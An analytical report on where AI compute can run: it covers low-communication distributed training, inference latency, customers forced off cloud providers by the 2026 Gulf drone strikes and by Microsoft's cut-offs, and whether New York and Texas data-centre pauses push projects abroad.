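A developer without such links can have the sites exchange less data. Google researchers published the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own data for many steps. It then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, add some momentum from earlier rounds, and apply the result to the shared model. They all start the next round from the updated weights.

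If our two sites exchange once in 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds for the same 16 trillion bits:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 3.2 billion bits per second, or 3.2 gigabits.

Many office buildings have a faster connection than that. But each site trains for 500 steps without updates from the others, so their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned.

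*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured how communicating less often affected a small language model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. With two machines, perplexity rose from 34.1 when they communicated at every step to 35.4 at every 128 steps and 36.4 at every 512. With four machines, communicating every 128 steps did slightly better than communicating at every step, so small differences may be due to chance. Communicating every 512 steps was again the worst.

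Other results are mixed. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo had matched ordinary training on perplexity with up to eight copies, but that few researchers had tested the models on practical tasks after further training. The paper's own version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

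Douillard and colleagues at Google got better results. They divide the model into 24 pieces and exchange one at each step, so each piece is synchronised once every 24 steps. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and sends the result back while the chips keep working, so no site waits for the others.

Researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread across the United States, and training ran about as fast as in a single data centre. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google's website, says the links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that ordinary synchronisation was more than 20 times slower. The researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning an ordinary run between regions would have reserved more capacity.

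To compare quality, the researchers used both this method and ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The largest model scored 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks with this method, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 with ordinary training. The method also worked with two generations of TPU in one run, even though the slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest. That would be useful to a displaced developer, who may have to use whatever chips are available.

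But a model with 9 billion parameters is small. Meta, which trains much larger ones, considers only "lossless" methods for its runs across buildings, which leave the mathematics of training unchanged. Li and colleagues explain that other methods could interfere with the work of the teams that tune and debug the model. If a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars starts to go wrong, engineers want to be able to rule out the exchange method as the cause.

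### Runs over the public internet

Home internet connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years over links that upload 60 megabits per second. But several groups have trained smaller models over the internet by exchanging data less often and compressing it.

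*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of March 2026, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join or leave during training. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. For every 4,096 parameters, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That comes to 896 bits, whereas sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. Each upload for the whole model was about 2 gigabytes.

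Douillard and colleagues had found that rounding each number to 2 bits raised their model's error by 32 percent. Covenant's method probably works despite such crude rounding because each participant records what it leaves out and adds it to later updates.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Where trained | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7 |
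| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than K2 and Llama 2 on some other tests, and the models were trained on different texts, so the table can't isolate the effect of the network. Still, the results are good evidence that scattered chips can train a respectable model. They are weaker evidence about the most capable models, because Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ run used as a comparison earlier.

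These methods would greatly reduce the capacity our model with one trillion parameters needs. The table assumes two sites and 10-second steps.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Link capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 2 terabytes | 10 seconds | 1,600 gigabits per second |
| Every 24 steps, as at Google | 2 terabytes | 4 minutes | 67 gigabits per second |
| Every 500 steps | 2 terabytes | 83 minutes | 3.2 gigabits per second |
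| Every 30 steps, with Covenant's compression | 27 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 0.7 gigabits per second |

The evidence for the last three rows comes from models with at most 72 billion parameters, so relying on it for a trillion-parameter model would be risky.

### Running a finished model

Inference is much easier to divide, because copies of a finished model don't have to exchange anything. Our developer could spread its 20,000 chips over 50 cities. Each site would receive the weights once and then handle only requests and answers, which are tiny for text.

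Users still have to wait for the signal to travel. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, the round trip takes 1 millisecond over 100 km of fibre, 10 milliseconds over 1,000 km and 100 milliseconds over 10,000 km. Signals on real routes take somewhat longer because of detours and equipment.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes inference as sensitive to delay and training as far less tied to a location. The point about training is right for the location of a whole cluster, but the point about inference overstates the effect of delay on many uses. Epoch AI estimates that spreading data centres across the eastern United States would save users at most about 25 milliseconds, while chatbots take seconds to begin an answer. A person asking for a legal summary wouldn't notice if the chips were on another continent. If an AI agent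 contacted its user's computer 200 times during a task, a delay of 100 milliseconds each time would add only 20 seconds.

A delay of a tenth of a second matters more in live speech, because it adds to the time the model needs to answer. Robots can require even shorter delays. One that corrects its movements 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction. A signal would take that long just to reach a data centre 1,000 km away and return, so the robot needs chips nearby or on board.

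The law can restrict where inference runs more than distance does. Brookings notes that even close allies may require some data to stay in the country. A hospital that must keep patient records in its own country can't process them on idle chips 50 km away across the border. The same applies to training on such data, which is why Chinese companies that train models abroad still adapt them to private Chinese data at home.

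### What a developer could do with four scattered clusters

Our developer could start serving customers from all four clusters within days, if the operators and the law allow it. This work comes closest to fitting the email comparison, although each request still needs a free chip.

Much of modern training is also easier to divide than the arithmetic for gradients suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts turn out. Most of the chips only produce attempts, which is inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a ratio of 3.9 to 5.4 such chips for every one that adjusted the weights. The model tried out its work in isolated environments spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions.

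With those ratios, about 3,100 to 4,100 of the developer's 20,000 chips would adjust the weights, so they would fit in one cluster of 5,000. The other clusters would send back their attempts and need only an occasional fresh copy of the model. Sending a 2-terabyte copy takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, so the developer might have to update the distant copies less often than it would like.

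The first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, depends most on fast links between chips. Without terabit links between the cities, the developer can try a low-communication method on a larger model than anyone is known to have trained that way, or it can train on one cluster and accept a longer run. For a model like Beam, the delay would be short. Its developer used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, and a cluster of 5,000 of the same chips would need about 27. But a run planned for three months on all 20,000 chips would take a year on one such cluster.

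## Customers forced to move: the Gulf strikes of 2026 and a cancelled military contract

A developer that chooses to switch data centres can compare offers and copy its files before it leaves. But in 2025 and 2026 several cloud customers had to move with little or no notice, some because of a war and others because their provider cut them off.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed several Iranian cities and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to Goel (2026) in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Over the next two days Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division.

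An AWS cloud region has at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 km of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Some customers run copies of their applications in more than one zone to guard against fires and power cuts.

AWS (2026) described the damage in a series of public notices. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. Customers with copies in the other two zones could keep working. The next morning a second UAE zone lost power, and so did a zone in Bahrain. AWS later said that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and struck close to one in Bahrain.

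The second failure in the UAE did much more harm than the first. AWS designed S3, its file storage service, to survive the loss of one zone. With two zones down, many attempts to save or retrieve a file failed. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, and the website for managing their accounts stopped working properly. The affected services included Bedrock, which gives customers access to finished AI models.

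Businesses, banks and government bodies relied on these services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Other technology companies did too, including Snowflake, which runs business databases on Amazon's machines. Snowflake reported in an incident report, *AWS*, that customers in the UAE region might be unable to sign in or run queries. Customers elsewhere hardly noticed the disruption, and AP contrasts the local effects of the strikes with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages worldwide.

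### Who got out, and what they left behind

AWS told customers to restore their backups in the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. On the first day it had suggested the neighbouring zones, but these filled up quickly. Less than five hours after the first strike, AWS warned that extra demand in those zones could mean long waits for new machines, and that some customers might have to accept a different type.

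Customers had to decide whether to move or wait for repairs, and AWS's early estimates made waiting look reasonable.

| Date of notice | What AWS expected |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | Recovery in several hours |
| 2 March | Recovery in at least a day |
| 30 April | Recovery in several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data stored only in Bahrain, or only in the first UAE zone |

The database company MongoDB, which also runs on AWS, kept a log of the outage. On 2 March, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) listed three options for customers: move to another region, add machines in another region, or wait. Customers who already had copies of their data in several regions had little to do.

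In Bahrain two zones were still working, but from 3 March AWS strongly advised customers to leave. On 25 March, The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity had disrupted the region again. The next day MongoDB also began to "strongly recommend" leaving, but in the same notice it told customers they could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain. Also on 26 March, the security company Palo Alto Networks advised its customers to move from Bahrain to Europe or India, according to its *Prisma Access*. By 1 April MongoDB's customers could neither move their Bahrain databases nor restore them from backups there.

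They had therefore had between 24 and 30 days to leave. That is enough for a large archive. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so over a connection of 10 gigabits per second it takes

8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

AWS says most of its Bahrain customers moved before the region failed, and most of those in the UAE have since restarted elsewhere. During the disruption, Amazon said "a large number" of Bahrain customers were already running their applications in other parts of the world. The company has an interest in saying this and has not published a count, but its claims are plausible because a typical business application needs only a few servers, of almost any kind.

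Some customers lost data for good, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Anyone whose only copy was in the first UAE zone had no warning. Others may have had a legal reason to stay. AWS told customers to choose a new region that suited their "data residency requirements", but a bank that must keep its records in Bahrain can't move them abroad without its regulator's permission.

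The strikes are weaker evidence about AI computing power, because the 2023 census found no AI chips in either country's cloud regions. AWS may have installed some since, but customers probably moved mostly databases and websites.

### Large AI clusters in the Gulf

The Gulf's most prominent AI project is Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI's partners include Oracle, Nvidia and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, said the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

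That date has passed. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) listed no chips running at the site. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts, about 253,000 H100-equivalents, in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. The complete campus would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025.

The war could make these dates too optimistic. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025, more than three months before the strikes. Epoch AI bases the December date partly on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman that is more than a year late. That delay suggests Stargate UAE might have been delayed even without a war.

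*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Iran threatened data centres throughout the region. According to Iran's state-controlled Fars News Agency, the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify how such centres support "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Iran could make a similar claim about a campus built for an American AI company. AP notes that the guards, fences and cameras at data centres are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, and that the buildings are hard to hide.

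The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI still signed other agreements in the country in November, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, which also says that funds in the region were discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But an agreement to supply AI to a government commits OpenAI to much less than a lease on a gigawatt of computing power would.

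Insurance would make the campus more expensive to run, though perhaps not by much. Ordinary property policies commonly exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover. Epoch AI puts the cost of the full campus at $37.9 billion. If war cover cost 1 percent of that each year, which is only an assumption, the premium would be $379 million. Spread over 2.02 million H100-equivalents and the 8,760 hours in a year, it comes to

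$379,000,000 ÷ (2,020,000 × 8,760) = $0.02 per H100-equivalent per hour.

That is less than 1 percent of the $2.74 that customers paid neoclouds for an H100 in October 2026. At a premium of 5 percent, the insurance would cost about 11 cents. These shares will grow if rents fall by 2028, but insurance that adds a few percent to the price wouldn't drive away many tenants. Tenants have more reason to fear losing the chips, because an insurance payment doesn't help a developer that can't find other chips to rent.

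American chip licences could also hold the campus back. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements seem to let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, that is 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, almost exactly what the first phase needs. Filling the whole campus would take eight years at that rate, or two years if newer, faster chips were each worth ten H100s. Whatever Iran does, Epoch AI's date of January 2028 looks hard to meet unless Washington raises the reported limit.

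### A contract that Microsoft cancelled

Microsoft cut off a customer because of how it used the Azure cloud. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure for mass surveillance. According to Amnesty International, the system stored and analysed millions of phone calls made by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August, noting that its standard terms forbid such use. About six weeks later its president, Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions of Israel's defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Amnesty International says the company still supplied other products to the ministry,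 some for military purposes.

Smith's account illustrates how little a cloud operator knows about its customers' work. During the review, Microsoft searched its own records, such as financial statements and emails, and not the ministry's files. It found evidence that the ministry had been using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Smith says The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

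The unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's report, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, says the move seems to have happened within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* says the unit was "reportedly moving" the data to AWS, which makes the transfer sound further along than The Guardian's sources described.

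Smith does not say how much data the unit kept in the Netherlands. The Guardian calls it an "enormous repository", and a move within days is possible even for a very large one. In five days, or 432,000 seconds, a connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry

100,000,000,000 × 432,000 ÷ 8 = 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 5.4 petabytes.

The unit therefore probably kept its recordings, but Microsoft's decision deprived it of some AI services and may have made other cloud companies more careful about the same customer. How much the unit lost depends on whether it could buy similar services elsewhere. Storage and speech analysis are easier to replace than a large training cluster.

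### Which military work can run far away

Analysts who search recorded calls don't need the computer nearby. Israel is about 3,300 km from the Netherlands, so a signal through optical fibre takes at least 33 milliseconds for a round trip, a delay an analyst wouldn't notice. An army can also train its models abroad and bring home only the finished weights. Either way, the army has to trust the cloud operator and the host government with its secrets.

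The same 33 milliseconds can be too long for a weapon. An interceptor that approaches its target at 1,000 metres per second covers 33 metres in that time, enough to miss. A small drone flying at 40 metres per second moves only 1.3 metres, so it could tolerate the delay. But it would need a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. A drone that must work without that link has to carry its own chips.

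Battlefield decisions lie in between. A commander who asks a model to compare scouting reports can wait several seconds, but can't go a day without the model if someone cuts a cable or bombs a data centre. An army can avoid this by keeping chips at its headquarters. If one copy of a large model runs on 36 of Nvidia's GB300s, at about 2.1 kilowatts each, it needs about 75 kilowatts, which a large diesel generator can supply.

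| Military use | Delay it can tolerate | Where the chips can be | Effect of losing rented machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model | Hours or more | Any country the army trusts | Training stops until the army finds another cluster |
| Analysing recorded calls or images | Minutes or hours | Any country the army trusts | Analysis stops, and data without a backup may be lost |
| Advising a headquarters | Seconds | Abroad if the link is reliable, otherwise on site | None if the chips are on site |
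| Guiding a weapon | Often a fraction of a second | In the weapon or close to it | None until the army needs a better model |

Cutting off rentals would therefore do little to stop an army from using models it already has. A few dozen chips are also easier to smuggle than the hundreds of thousands that have probably entered China illegally. The cut-off would matter more for training new models and searching very large amounts of data, which take far more chips.

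### A refinery without its emails

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The Russian oil company Rosneft is one of its main backers. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara because of the sanctions, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports.

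Nayara complained that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to software it had fully paid for, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for email. But Rediff could not recover the emails and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

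Nayara got its Microsoft services back by going to court. Microsoft restored them on 30 July, just before a hearing in the Delhi High Court. The court then closed the case and told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns Nayara raised, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara cut its refinery's output around that time, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of software.

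### Why some customers could move and others couldn't

| Customers | Warning | What they had to move | Capacity elsewhere | Willing provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS customers in the first UAE zone | None | Applications and files | Scarce in the next zones, available overseas | AWS |
| AWS customers in Bahrain | 24 to 30 days | Applications and files | Available overseas | AWS |
| Unit 8200 | About seven weeks from the article to the cut-off | A very large archive of recorded calls | Apparently found within days | AWS, according to unnamed sources |
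| Nayara | Ten days at most after the sanctions | Emails, files and office software | Basic email | Rediff |

Whether customers could still reach their data seems to have mattered more than how much they had. Unit 8200 apparently moved an enormous archive in days, while Nayara couldn't retrieve even its old emails, a much smaller amount of data. A backup in a second AWS region would have been enough for the customers in Bahrain, but Nayara would have needed one with an operator other than Microsoft.

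The Gulf customers could find a willing provider most easily, because AWS wanted to keep them and had data centres on other continents. It was harder for Nayara, because Microsoft's large American competitors also do business in Europe and would have had the same reason to refuse a company under EU sanctions. Rediff could take the risk, but it couldn't offer everything that Microsoft did.

None of these customers is known to have needed thousands of AI chips. If our developer with 20,000 chips had been training its trillion-parameter model in the UAE on 1 March 2026, and saving a copy in Europe every hour, it would have lost at most an hour of work to the strike. Even with a month's warning, however, it would have struggled to find another cluster during that spring's shortage, and might have had to wait until the autumn to finish training.

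## Whether construction pauses in New York and Texas send data centres abroad

Many people expect that if one place restricts data centres, companies will build the same capacity elsewhere. *Resolved*, the essay for student debaters, makes this argument about a nationwide US halt. Nobody has tried that, but in the summer of 2026 New York paused some environmental permits for large data centres, and Texas stopped approving their connections to its main power grid.

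### New York's order

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It covers data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, and tells New York's environmental department to stop processing certain permits that were pending or incomplete that day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs only a town's approval can go ahead. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. The displaced developer could probably still build a data centre for its 20,000 chips, because even if they were all Nvidia GB300s, they would draw only about 42 megawatts.

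Under Hochul's order, the pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the environmental effects of data centres. The study has no deadline, although Hochul described the pause as lasting up to a year. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

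The order probably holds up a 500-megawatt data centre in Genesee County, in western New York. A project twice that size, in East Fishkill, was already in trouble before Hochul acted. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that the town board passed its own three-year moratorium in June. Ending the state's pause therefore wouldn't revive that project.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the ERCOT grid, which covers most of Texas. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent of them came from data centres. ERCOT also postponed a study of how much power it could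 give the first group of projects.

The pause had large gaps. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that it didn't cover places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or projects that bring their own power. In September Abbott partly closed the second gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the agency suspended some construction permits it was still clearing after campaigners noticed them.

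The environmental agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, and its first data-centre permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Work also continued at sites that already had approval. By September Oracle had received six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around the start of November.

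ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later. The audit may not settle whether construction can go ahead, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January.

### Looking for projects that moved

No company appears to have announced that it is taking a project abroad because of either pause. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned in July that New York's pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere. By October its head, Julie Samuels, was calling Hochul's approach "pretty moderate" compared with the legislature's stricter bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). In Texas, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that several operators had publicly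 accepted Abbott's terms within a week. They seem to have preferred bargaining with the state to leaving it.

The lack of announcements is weak evidence, because the pauses are recent and a company can put its next project elsewhere without explaining why. The Texas audit won't make such moves much easier to trace. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, but only six had been willing by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Regulators won't name the rest.

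The most obvious destination for a blocked project is another American state, where the chips need no export licence. But other states are becoming less welcoming. KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Oregon has paused air and water permits for data centres until July 2027, and that Amazon warned this could cost the state billions of dollars in investment. At least 15 more states are considering a ban or pause. In Pennsylvania, a township near Philadelphia rejected five data centres even though the developers had promised to generate their own electricity, according to PhillyVoice's *Data center developers withdraw applications for King of Prussia project* (2026). The developers are suing.

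Some of the capacity that disappears from Texas's queue won't appear anywhere else, because nobody was going to build it. Data centres account for about 427 of the 474 gigawatts in the queue, while Epoch AI expects all the world's AI data centres to use somewhat more than 100 gigawatts in 2030. The chairman of the Texas utility commission has said that much of the requested load won't come. Developers also file requests for several sites and build on whichever gets power first. A developer with a second application under way in another state can leave Texas quickly, but anyone comparing the two states' queues could mistake the duplicate request for a project that moved.

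### What a delay costs

Whether a company waits out a pause or builds abroad depends partly on how much money it would lose by waiting. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. It estimates the centre's costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, and the time from approval to the first running chips. That time is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure is the average of 18 months for a project with its own generators and 30 for one that waits for a grid connection.

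In the model, a year's delay costs the American project about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost it $338 million.

Electricity matters relatively little because the chips earn so much. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $61 million at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the data centre to take in nearly $200 million a month at first, enough to cover the year's electricity bill in about nine days.

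A year's delay doesn't cost a full year of revenue, because the data centre still runs for twelve years afterwards. Most of the loss comes from waiting for the money. The model discounts future income by about 6 percent a year, so if a project worth $10 billion starts a year late, its value falls by

$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) = $566 million,

which is almost the whole of the estimated loss. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the same sum gives $909 million.

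The result therefore depends mainly on the discount rate and the project's value, which is the less certain of the two. The model assumes that each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time. SpaceX was charging about that price for small Blackwell clusters in November 2026, but large customers with long contracts usually pay less. The model also assumes that later generations of chips will be about as profitable as today's. If profits shrink instead, a delayed project will lose more than the model estimates.

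A company that trains its own models could lose even more, because a delayed data centre can delay a model and leave the company with fewer customers. That may be why such companies will pay for expensive on-site generators to start sooner.

### Waiting or starting again

These times roughly show when leaving makes sense. Suppose a company has just received approval for an ordinary American data centre when its state imposes a pause.

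| Choice | Months until the first chips run |
| --- | --- |
| Start again in the UAE | 22 |
| Start again in another American state | 24 |
| Wait out a pause of four and a half months | About 28 |
| Start again in the United Kingdom | 34 |
| Wait out a pause of a year | 36 |
| Start again in South Korea | 40 |
| Start again in Germany | 42 |

The table makes moving look faster than it would be, because Carnegie's times leave out finding land and early planning, which the company has already done at its first site. If those steps take six months, moving to another state would be no faster than waiting out a pause as long as the one in Texas, though it would still be faster than waiting for a year. Moving to Britain would not be faster than waiting for a year, and moving to Germany would be slower than waiting in either case.

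Of these foreign countries, only the UAE looks faster, and only by two months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate to low confidence in their figures outside the United States, and a six-month delay from the war would put the UAE behind. A company moving there would also need American licences for its chips.

A year's delay across the whole United States would drop the country from second to fifth in Carnegie's ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. American developers can build quickly partly because they can choose among fifty states, so each new state pause makes foreign sites more attractive.

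A developer in Texas may not have to leave if it can generate its own power, which Carnegie estimates would let it start a year sooner than waiting for the grid. But large gas turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold everything it can make through 2028.

### Why Bitcoin miners could move faster

People who think computing always escapes restrictions often point to China's ban on Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that compete to add entries to Bitcoin's shared ledger, and earn new coins when they succeed. China was the centre of this business until the government shut it down in mid-2021.

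The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the usual source for these figures, estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from about 46 percent in April 2021 to zero in July. By August the American share had risen from about 17 to 35 percent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent.

Much of that rise would have happened without any machines moving. If the Chinese machines had been switched off and nobody else had added any, the American share would have risen to 17 ÷ 0.54, or 31 percent, and Kazakhstan's to 15 percent. So the August figures are evidence of only a modest number of machines running in new places. The total amount of mining is better evidence. It dropped sharply in June and was back to its old level around the end of the year. Some of that recovery came from new machines, but many old ones were clearly running again elsewhere within about six months.

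Other miners never left China. In September 2021 China's estimated share of mining jumped from zero to more than a fifth. Miners could hardly have rebuilt so much in a month, and the Cambridge researchers thought many had kept working in secret. The estimates rely on the internet addresses of miners in a few participating pools (groups that combine their computing and share the proceeds), and miners can easily disguise their addresses. China's real share was therefore probably never zero, and nobody knows how many machines went abroad.

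AI clusters are much harder to move than Bitcoin machines. Each Bitcoin machine works alone and needs very little data, so its owner can put it in a shed or shipping container beside a cheap source of power. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips usually needs liquid cooling, and for training it also needs fast links to many other racks. Bitcoin miners in China also had to move, hide or shut down, whereas New York and Texas let existing data centres keep running, so their owners have no reason to move equipment.

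### Moving machines, deliveries and building sites

About 80 percent of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on computing equipment, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. A company could therefore move most of a data centre's value by lorry or plane. The building and its power supply make up most of the rest, and they take far longer to replace.

| What moves | Rough time | What the company needs first |
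| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed machines | One to four months | A finished building with enough power and cooling |
| Chips not yet delivered | A few weeks to three months | The same |
| A planned data centre | 22 to 42 months, plus early planning | Land, permits and a source of power |

The first two times are estimates based on how long CoreWeave takes to install delivered hardware. The first also includes up to a month for dismantling and shipping. A company would seldom choose that option, because a 100-megawatt data centre would lose nearly $200 million in revenue for each month its machines were off.

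Project owners are much more likely to redirect chip deliveries. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so most projects affected by the two pauses probably have none yet. The owners can send the chips to any building that is ready, including one abroad if the export rules allow it.

### Whether the total falls

How a pause in New York affects the world's supply of compute depends on whether chips or buildings with power are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, the pause doesn't reduce the total, because every chip meant for New York will run in another building. If buildings with power are scarcer, some chips will sit unused in warehouses. Both have been in short supply, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is power.

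The 500-megawatt project in Genesee County would hold about a million H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those planned for Stargate UAE. The world added roughly that many every month in 2025. Delaying the project for a year would hurt its owner and any customer that had reserved the chips, but would be hard to notice in the world total, even if none of those chips ran elsewhere in the meantime.

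So far the pauses have probably delayed some projects, pushed others towards gas turbines or other states, and sent little or nothing abroad. A moratorium lasting several years in Texas would be a stronger test of whether pauses send projects abroad, because Texas has been one of the fastest places to build and has far more projects than New York.

Companies may also accept strict conditions if the state decides quickly. Hochul has suggested that developers pay local communities $1 million per megawatt. For a 100-megawatt data centre that would be $100 million, less than the $178 million that Carnegie estimates a three-month delay would cost.
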